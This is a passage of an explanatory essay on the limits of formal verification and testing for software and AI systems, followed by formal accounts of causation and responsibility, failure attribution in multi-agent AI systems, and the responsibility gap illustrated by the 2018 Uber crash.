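The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. Logic can settle what follows from the text of a program and the definition of an abstract machine, but what a physical computer will do when it runs the program is an empirical question. One plus one is two, but a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres. Similarly, a proof about a program remains valid if the chip running it overheats, but it doesn't establish what the chip will do, which is what the chip's owner wants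 to know.

Engineers in every field face this problem. Calculations for a bridge are only as good as the figures for the steel, but those figures are good enough for people to rely on bridges. Fetzer's point is stronger when nobody has good figures. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument about AI in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson expects guarantees only about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods, rather than strong guarantees about how AI systems will behave in it. Dickson also thinks that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. For instance, proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have.

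### Writing down "does no harm"

The most natural specification for a safe system would be that it does no harm, but this is hard to write in terms a machine can check. "Nobody is ever injured" is precise enough, but a hospital's scheduling program would violate it whenever a patient fell out of bed. "The program never causes an injury" needs a definition of causing, and it also forbids a program from recommending surgery. "The program never causes an injury that the benefits don't outweigh" needs a scale for comparing injuries with benefits, and people disagree about that.

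Chatbots are harder still, because a property of the text alone cannot always separate a harmful reply from a harmless one. The same clear explanation of how to pick a lock is useful to a tenant who has lost the key and to a burglar.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. The engine, like a database, has a job that engineers can define. There is no formula for a good seat, so its design depends on guidelines, customers' demands and taste. The closer a layer of software is to its users, the more it resembles the seat, and Keles thinks a single notion of correctness is impossible for such layers. Nearly everything people care about in a chatbot belongs to these layers.

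Supporters of formal methods can reply that they don't need to specify "no harm" in full. The requirement that "the two cars never touch" rules out one serious harm exactly, and engineers can add others. That is a good reply for cars, because people have had a century to learn what goes wrong with them, but it is less convincing for a new product. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application, even after somebody has specified how it should behave.

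Even an exact specification needs a model. With the figures used earlier for two cars at 20 m/s, the driving rule requires a gap of 40.4 m, assuming the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². A follower at 42 m therefore obeys the rule. But a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at 10 m/s². If the lead car does so, it stops in 20 m, and the follower has 62 m in which to stop. In the worst case the follower needs 65.4 m, so it hits the stationary car at about 5 m/s. The theorem doesn't apply to this crash because it covers only lead cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

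An engineer can raise the assumed figure to 10 m/s², which lengthens the safe gap to 45.4 m. But as with the worn brakes, only outside evidence can show that the old figure was wrong. In this sense, the sceptics are right that testing comes first.

Testing has a similar weakness, since a team that tested only with ordinary family cars would also have missed this crash. But a test has the advantage that it can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, because it uses real tyres on a real road, whether or not anyone has modelled them.

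### What has to be right besides the proof

A bug report can include the input that causes the bug, so anyone can run the program on that input and watch it crash. Keles argues that this makes a bug report much easier for a person to check than a claim of verification, which covers every run of the program rather than one. A machine can check the proof, but people still have to look for mistakes in the trusted base.

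An attack on a verified program in 2026 gives a good picture of where such mistakes occur. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in the language of the proof assistant Lean, and had proved it correct. One of the main theorems is

decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

for any data *d* smaller than one gigabyte. (Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the project proved others about the stages of compression.)

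*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then tried to break the program. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. It used fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In about 19 hours it ran the program nearly 106 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code.

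It did find a serious one underneath, in the Lean runtime, which is unverified C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. The computer keeps such numbers in 64 bits, so a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime computes

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

and requests only 23 bytes. It then tries to read the full claimed length into that space, which could overwrite other data. A ZIP file of just 156 bytes can trigger the fault. The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, because the project had proved nothing about that part.

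One night's attack on one program is limited evidence, but a longer record shows a similar pattern. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) reviews nine years of HACL\*, a widely used library of verified cryptography. The library's 245,000 lines of verified source produce about 135,000 lines of running code, which depend on another 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The project twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, which makes up little more than 1 per cent of the running code.

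Cryspen, which makes verified cryptographic software, wrote this during a public quarrel. Symbolic Software (2026), another cryptography firm, had published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and says that Cryspen closed the fixes it had proposed and accused it of bad faith. Customers who took "verified" to mean "free of bugs" had reason to feel misled.

Proof checkers can also be wrong. Lean checks each step of a proof with a fairly small program called the kernel. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in summer 2026 a kernel bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers.

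The kernel is the easiest part of the trusted base to repair, because engineers can write several kernels and compare them. The developers of Lean (2026) explain in slides from June that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that no kernel would catch alone. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematicians who checked it ran several independent checkers, including two formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

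Checking a proof with several kernels doesn't help if the theorem is about the wrong thing. Keles points out that people trust CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, because experts reviewed them extensively and others built on them for years. De Millo and colleagues described theorems gaining trust in much the same way. CompCert and seL4 still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, and there are far too few reviewers to give all of it the same attention. Keles therefore wants people to stop using that phrase and instead state which properties of which program have been proved, and what the proof assumes.

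AI has overwhelmed reviewers of bug reports too, which weakens Keles's contrast. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, of which outside firms had reviewed 1,900 by late May. About 91 per cent of those reviewed were real, though the firms probably didn't receive a random sample. Among 27 published bugs with official identifiers, the model had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. One attack needed a privileged internal credential that few attackers would have. A person can quickly check that an input crashes a program. But whether the crash matters depends on how people use the program, so here too someone has to make correct assumptions about the program's environment.

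### Proofs for 123 libraries

For decades, sceptics of formal proof could also point to its cost. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) note in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that seL4 and CompCert each took many person-years of expert work. Most companies would never pay for that, so proof was irrelevant in practice to most software.

This has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. They were therefore among the more thoroughly tested programs in the world, which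 makes it harder to find bugs in them that testing had missed.

The project needed a specification for each library and found a neat way to get one. A fuzz test contains an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. For an entry point *e*, the difference between the two kinds of evidence is roughly this:

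- Testing: *e*(*b*) ends normally for the inputs *b* that the fuzzer tried.
- Proof: *e*(*b*) ends normally for every input *b* smaller than 64 MB.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a program "ends normally" when it exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). Claude proved this for 239 entry points, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

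Attempting the proofs exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another depends on the order in which a program performs certain file operations. In a third, a decompressor's counter could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory. Claude also fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed code.

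Smith puts the proofs at 180 million lines, and Keles mentions a billion lines of Rocq for the same project. Nobody will read proofs that long, but a reliable checker makes reading them unnecessary. De Millo and colleagues turned out to be wrong that people must read a proof before it can be trusted.

According to RBC-Ukraine, the guarantees for the "123 verified libraries" apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all their libraries built in, running on a model of Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't cover the x86 version, because a compiler produces different instructions for each.

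*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program, which begins to close that gap. Both projects verify compiled code instead of source code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The same processor model also works for programs written in many languages. Keles welcomes this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

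Freedom from crashes is also an unusually convenient property, because it applies to every program and can be checked without knowing what the program is for. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the output is correct. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would pass as long as it didn't crash.

### Who supplies the rule

To catch the black rectangle, a verifier needs a rule about what the decoder should do. A rule that a program must always follow is called an invariant, and programmers often leave invariants unwritten. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes how Anthropic compared four ways for an AI model to find bugs that violate invariants in December 2026.

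The researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png, and gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. In half the trials they also supplied the invariant. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. It succeeded if any input produced different results on the faulty and repaired versions.

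| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 (of 13 the model suspected) |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument in ordinary prose that the code always follows the rule it is meant to follow. If the model can't justify a step, that may point to a bug. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and calculates which inputs would make the program take each path.

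The rule made far more difference than the choice between the two best methods. Proofs found 13 more bugs with the rule than without it, and code review found nine more. Without the rule, code review found three more of the 21 bugs than proof did, but that gap could easily be chance.

The result is weaker evidence for formal methods than it appears. No machine checked the proofs, and the scoring depended on the inputs the model submitted, so a badly flawed argument could still earn a point. The experiment wasn't a fair test of fuzzing either, because fuzzers mostly detect crashes. The researchers chose bugs that break a program's own rules, and many of those bugs produce a wrong answer without crashing the program.

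Memory may also have inflated the scores. When the researchers named the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. Memory can't explain all of the results, though, because the newer Mythos 5.2 used code review to find five of the nine bugs that no model had shown any sign of recognizing.

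The informal proofs also uncovered more than 100 new bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which is meant to block programs that are unsafe to run inside the operating system but had been letting some of them through.

Testers need properties to check as much as provers do. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have and tests them on many generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which scientists use constantly. The theorem about lean-zip, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, is a typical example of such a property. Writing the property down is the hardest step, and most of the disagreement between testers and provers starts after it, when a tester can try the property on a million files and a prover can try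 to establish it for all of them.

### Can AI write the specification?

If choosing the rule is the bottleneck, AI might be able to do that too. The best evidence for this comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, in which Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small exercises. For each one, an agent reads an English description, writes a specification in Lean, writes a program, and proves that the program meets the specification. When the benchmark appeared, the best system completed one exercise. By the same scoring, the agents in this study completed up to 59, though with newer tools and more time.

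Problems with the CLEVER benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. CLEVER accepts a specification only if the agent proves it equivalent to a human-written reference, and 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

One common mistake is easy to make. Take a function that should return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. The specification should be

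for every list: not empty → the result is the largest number

where the arrow means "if … then". Someone in a hurry might write

for every list: not empty ∧ the result is the largest number

which requires every list to be non-empty. That is false for the empty list, so no program can satisfy it. Fifteen references had an error of this type.

A failed proof would reveal that mistake. Other mistakes make a specification too weak, and then the proof succeeds. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references, and another company's model did so against 33. Anyone who checked only whether the proof succeeded would have accepted all of these programs.

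The AI's own specifications were much better. Sosso and colleagues count 98.8 per cent of the best agent's specifications as valid, taking its several attempts together. That figure is based mostly on the agents' own judgement, which the researchers inspected. CLEVER's developers confirmed only the errors in the references. Another 13 tasks had descriptions that allowed more than one reasonable reading, often about unusual inputs, and logic alone cannot determine which reading the customer intended.

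CLEVER's tasks are single short functions with clear descriptions, and the results are worse for messier problems. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that might contain a bug. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were weak or that copied its mistake. For example, if a museum wants half-price tickets for children under 12 and the program also gives them to 12-year-olds, a model might follow the program and specify "12 or under". The proof would then succeed despite the bug. Better prompts reduced such problems but didn't eliminate them.

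*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tried three models on 303 C functions and found only modest success, mainly because the specifications weren't precise enough about memory. Models have improved a lot since the ones it tested. *LiveFMBench* (2026) warns that errors in specifications are often subtle, such as failing to state what a program must not change. A specification for a bank transfer might correctly describe the payer's and the payee's balances but omit that nobody else's should change.

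People who use these tools on real projects report a similar division of labour. In Klaus and colleagues' work on cryptographic code, an AI prover completed the proofs of two theorems without help, but people designed the specifications. The team expects this to change as provers improve. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people had to review dozens of times. For a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean, but the Succinct team found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

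Specifying a system can be worth the effort even before there is any program to test. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proof work on a blockchain's method for ensuring that users can pay their fees. The work began when the design existed only as a document, before there was code to test, and within a few weeks it exposed a bug in the design.

### What only tests can reach

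The work of 2026 therefore answers one of the sceptics' complaints but not another. Proof has become practical for a great deal of conventional software, but people still have to choose the property to prove, and none of the programs verified is a learned model. An image decoder has source code, from which an AI agent can often work out what the programmers intended. A language model's weights contain nothing comparable, and nobody wrote down rules for them. Verifiers that work directly on neural networks still can't handle anything close to the size of a large language model.

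AI products contain plenty of conventional software, including the code that opens users' files and checks which tools an agent may use. Engineers can reasonably hope to prove that a malformed image will never crash that code, or that an agent can't run a command outside its permitted list. But they have to run the model to find out whether it describes the image correctly or chooses a sensible command from the list.

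Running it is a poor way to learn about rare failures. If each use of a system fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in a million, testers need

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes about 3 million tests without a single failure. If the developers then retrain the model, they have to start again. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers don't behave like ordinary users, since they search for the one input in a million that works and then use it as often as they like. A proof could rule out such inputs altogether, but only if somebody could specify them and a verifier could cope with a model of that size.

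## Does causal analysis settle who is responsible?

When a failure gets past both the tests and the proofs, people want to know who is responsible, but a list of causes may not be enough to determine that. In the earlier crash between two cars, a longer gap, harder braking by the follower or gentler braking by the lead car would each have prevented the collision, yet only the short gap broke a rule. Researchers have more careful definitions of a cause than the what-if test used there, and formulas that turn causes into scores, but these may or may not come closer to identifying who is responsible.

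### What counts as a cause

Lawyers call the what-if test the "but-for" test. Under it, an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that event. The test goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same harm. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the but-for test implies that Suzy's throw wasn't a cause, which hardly anyone accepts.

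Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the latest of three versions of a definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. It describes the world with variables and equations, as in the earlier model of a car with a safety driver. An event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened.
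2. There is another value *x*′ and a set *W* of other variables such that, if *X* had been *x*′ while everything in *W* kept its actual value, the outcome would not have happened.
3. *X* = *x* contains nothing superfluous. (*X* can stand for several events at once. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.)

Most of the work happens in condition 2, which is the but-for test if *W* is empty. For the bottle, with ∨ for "or", the equations are:

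Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬(Suzy hits)

bottle shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. If Suzy hadn't thrown, then under the equations alone Billy's rock would have hit and the bottle would still have shattered. But condition 2 lets the analyst hold "Billy hits" at its actual value, false. Then neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would have hit without it, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes this method of holding variables fixed as following causality along one path while fixing the variables off that path.

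The answer depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model. If the model contains only Suzy's and Billy's throws, and not who hit the bottle, the two throwers are interchangeable. Neither throw is then a cause by itself. Together they count as a single cause, because both would have to change to save the bottle.

What counts as a cause also depends on the version of the definition. The two older versions let the analyst give other variables values they never had. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Because the antidote would have mattered if there had been poison, the older versions count it as a cause of the drinker's survival, while the 2015 version does not.

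In a harder variant, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote and the assassin wants the bodyguard to look good. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote now counts as a cause of survival, although the assassin would not have used poison without it. Halpern thinks the definition must be supplemented here with a judgement about which situations are normal. Such judgements often draw on what people are supposed to do, so a norm may enter the causal analysis before anyone considers responsibility.

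Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### From causes to scores

Causation is all or nothing, but people often want to say that one party was more responsible than another. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility:

1/(1 + *k*)

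Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone. An event that is not a cause gets zero.

Suppose eleven people vote and one candidate wins 11–0. No single vote made the difference. If five of the others had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1, and the five who voted for the loser have 0.

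The Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a jointly earned profit fairly, gives different numbers. Suppose people get the chance to act differently one at a time, in random order. A person's Shapley share is the probability that the outcome becomes avoidable exactly when that person's turn comes. As a formula, with *n* people, it is

Sh(*i*) = (1/*n*!) Σ [*g*(everyone up to and including *i*) − *g*(everyone before *i*)]

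The sum runs over all *n*! orders, and *g* is 1 for a group that could have prevented the outcome and 0 for any other group. At 6–5, the first majority voter to switch reverses the result, so each has a share of 1/6. At 11–0 it takes six switches, and the sixth person is equally likely to be any of the eleven:

| Vote | Voters | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | Each of the eleven | 1/6 | 1/11 |
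| 6–5 | Each of the majority | 1 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 | Each of the minority | 0 | 0 |

Shapley shares add up to 1, which makes them suitable for dividing a bill. The degrees of responsibility after the 6–5 vote add up to 6, because each one separately measures how close a person came to being decisive.

Both formulas are easy to apply to the two cars but don't help much. Changing the short gap, the follower's gentle braking or the lead car's hard braking would have prevented the crash on its own, so all three have a degree of 1. Whichever comes first in a random order makes the crash avoidable, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3, and neither score reflects the broken rule.

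The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. If the follower had been travelling at 15 m/s when the braking began, it would have needed about 40 m to stop and had 55 m available, so its speed can also be listed as a cause. That makes four causes with 1/4 each, and the lead car's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If the analyst instead treats each car as one player, since either could have prevented the crash, the lead car's share rises to 1/2. An insurer could therefore pay less by choosing a favourable list, without making any arithmetic errors.

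The scores partly reflect how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings from the social sciences, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged how responsible individuals were for a group's result in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the judgements better than both a simple but-for model and a model based on how far each player's count was from the truth. This evidence comes from a game with clear rules, where nobody disputes what each player was supposed to do.

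### The dispute about Billy

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) replaces the equations with a game tree, which records who could act at each point and what they knew. This makes it possible to distinguish several kinds of responsibility that usually go by the same name.

Forward-looking responsibility concerns what people could guarantee before anything has happened. In the vote, any six of the eleven people can together ensure a result, so each person has a forward-looking share of 1/11. Backward-looking responsibility concerns one course of events. After the 6–5 result, each majority voter has a share of 1/6 and the others have none. An engineer might use the forward-looking kind at the design stage to find out whether safety depends on a single component, while an investigator needs the backward-looking kind.

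What people knew also matters when assigning responsibility for past events. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. If knowledge doesn't count, the marksman with the live bullet bears all the responsibility. If it does count, each bears 1/10, because nobody could have known that their own shot would kill, and only all ten together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner. Chockler and Halpern reach the same numbers, but they call the first quantity responsibility and the second blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew.

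They add that courts may care less about what a doctor knew of a drug's side effects than about what the doctor should have known. A causal model does not determine what the doctor should have known, so someone has to specify it.

The two approaches disagree about Billy. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) would have made her throw decisive, and they give Billy 0. Baier and colleagues give them 1/2 each. They object to the step in Chockler and Halpern's analysis where Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock still misses, because nobody chose for the rock to miss. In their framework, the analyst may change only what agents do. The shares are equal because Suzy and Billy could have saved the bottle only together, and both acted in the same way on the same information.

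Their best argument replaces the children with two assassins, who shoot the same victim at the same moment without knowing about each other. Whose bullet arrives first is a matter of physics, and it would be strange if that settled which of them was responsible. But a criminal court might well convict one of murder and the other of attempted murder, which distinguishes between them while treating both as culpable. The zero is a reasonable answer to "whose rock broke the bottle?", and the half to "who behaved in a way that would break it?" An investigator has to decide which question is relevant under the law or the contract.

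Even Suzy's degree of 1/2 depends on a choice by the analyst. If the analyst may suppose that Billy threw perfectly and missed anyway, the only change needed to the actual facts is that Suzy doesn't throw, and her degree becomes 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that an analyst may want to exclude that possibility as unreasonable, but Halpern's 2015 definition relies on it.

The scores can also take a lot of computation. Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that checking whether a given group was responsible takes polynomial time in the size of the game tree, which is fast by the standards of the subject. An individual's share is harder to compute because it depends on many groups, and thirty agents can form more than a billion of them. The survey by Baier and colleagues that connected coverage with causation also describes a Shapley score for how much each state of a formal model matters to a temporal-logic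 requirement. In general, even checking whether a state's score is above zero can take doubly exponential time. Doubly exponential functions grow very quickly: 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for *n* = 6. Restricted classes of requirement take less time, and a crash with five suspected causes involves only 32 groups. Computation becomes a serious problem when someone wants scores for every component of a large system.

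### What the agent was trying to do

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions. They write that nobody doubts President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging his decision morally requires knowing what else he could have done and what would have followed. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) builds further definitions on the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause, and notes that another counterfactual definition could replace it without affecting them. A good deal of what people mean by responsibility evidently lies in these further definitions rather than in the definition of a cause.

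A planner that has learned by trial and error stores no goals that an investigator could read, so the investigator has to infer its intentions from its choices. Cano Córdoba infers intentions in a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent chooses an action in each state and chance determines what happens next. The intention quotient described earlier is near 1 for an agent that behaves as if it wanted the collision. Cano Córdoba calls the agent's influence over the outcome its agency.

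Averaging over a whole run requires some care, because a driver's choices on sheer ice reveal little about what the driver wanted. Cano Córdoba therefore weights each state's quotient by its agency. Take a run with two states, one with a quotient of 0.9 and agency of 0.8, the other with a quotient of 0.2 and agency of 0.1. The weighted average is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

whereas a plain average would be 0.55. The method reports intent if average agency is at least 0.5 and the quotient is at least 0.75. It reports no intent if agency is high enough and the quotient is at most 0.25. In all other cases it adds variations on the run until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches a limit. A court could set stricter thresholds for a criminal charge than for a claim for damages.

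The earlier results for three planners at a crosswalk mean more beside what Cano Córdoba wrote each planner to do:

| What the planner was written to do | Runs examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intent |
| Ignore the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drive cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | No intent |

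(The first planner's figures differ slightly from those given earlier, which were averages over five repetitions of the analysis.)

The findings match how the planners were written, which is encouraging, but three hand-made planners in one scene are a small test. Cano Córdoba says a thorough validation would compare the scores with people's impressions of what each agent intended, and leaves that experiment to others.

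The reckless planner doesn't take into account whether anyone is in the road, and after 100 runs the method still returns "not enough evidence". That result is correct about intent, since a car that ignores people isn't trying to hit them, but a court that punishes recklessness would easily find against this planner. Cano Córdoba sensibly suggests that mid-range quotients can indicate recklessness or negligence. However, they could also come from a planner that balances several legitimate goals, and telling these cases apart requires a standard of care.

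Errors in perception can have the opposite effect, making the method find intent where there is none. Suppose a car's camera mistakes 30 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs. The car then speeds up whenever it enters a 30 km/h zone, just as a car that intended to speed there would. The method would report evidence of intent, even though the car is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba defends this result because, for other road users, a systematic flaw of this kind is as bad as real intent. That is a fair reason to recall the car, but it gives little support for accusing its designers of wanting it to speed.

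### Which agent in the team went wrong?

Companies increasingly build software from several language-model agents. One agent might plan a task while others search the web or write code. When the system gets something wrong, engineers have a long log to examine and many possible causes to consider.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) made finding the agent responsible for a failure a research problem and introduced a benchmark, Who&When, with logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to identify both the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since spring 2025, so these figures are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current tools.

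Correcting a planner's bad instruction might have saved the task, but so might a check by the agent that received it. Both mistakes pass the but-for test, and the benchmark picks the earlier one by convention. That convention is sensible for debugging, but applied to the two cars, it would blame whichever mistake came first, and liability law has no such general rule.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduces CHIEF, a method that organises the log into a graph of causes and effects instead of treating it as one long text. Its test set is still Who&When, which contains just 184 failures: 126 from systems that an algorithm generated and 58 from one that people built by hand. Human experts labelled the failures over several rounds until they agreed.

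Because there are so few cases, much of the newer work has gone into producing more data. *ReCast* (2026) uses a much larger successor, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. The dataset's designers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. *ReCast* uses the 6,257 text-only cases and keeps 1,251 of them for testing, with no task appearing in both the training and the test data.

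*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, questions whether automatically produced labels are reliable for logs this complicated. It provides 289 cases that experts labelled from several perspectives, because the right attribution is often ambiguous. A planted error gives a label that nobody can dispute, but a natural failure may involve three mistakes, none of which would have caused the failure alone. A method could therefore be excellent at finding planted errors and still not help an investigator when two companies each blame the other's agent.

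Chance is a further difficulty. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, while language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random. If a team succeeds in 40 per cent of reruns with no correction at all, then one successful rerun after a correction proves little. Engineers need many reruns and a probabilistic idea of a cause, which usually begins with the condition

*P*(failure | mistake) > *P*(failure | no mistake)

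where the bar means "given". The survey by Baier and colleagues points out that this inequality holds equally well with the mistake and the failure swapped, so a definition must add at least that the cause came first. They also describe the mathematics of causation in probabilistic systems as less well understood than in deterministic ones.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The makers of a learning machine don't fix its final behaviour and its operators can't foresee it, so neither group has enough control to be responsible. He concluded that society must either do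 without such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from "cannot predict this action" to "has no control". A dog's owner can't predict a particular bite, but knows that dogs bite and can keep the dog on a lead. Similarly, a company that sells a learning system knows what kinds of mistake to expect, and decides how much to test the system and where to allow its use. The law can also make the company pay compensation without proof that it was at fault. Some of Matthias's worry remains, though, because people who lose a relative often want more than money from a party that did nothing wrong.

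Formal scores nearly always assign responsibility to someone, but they don't answer Matthias's question of whom it would be fair to blame. In the framework of Baier and colleagues, everyone's share can be zero only if the agents' actions made no difference to the outcome or if the agents together could not have ensured a different one. Otherwise the shares add up to 1. But a share can go to ten people who had no way of knowing about one another, merely because they could have prevented the harm by acting together.

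Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. Kacianka and Pretschner make a similar point about aviation, where "pilot error" often turns out to be a complex interaction between the crew and the aircraft's systems.

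In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while the car drove itself, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

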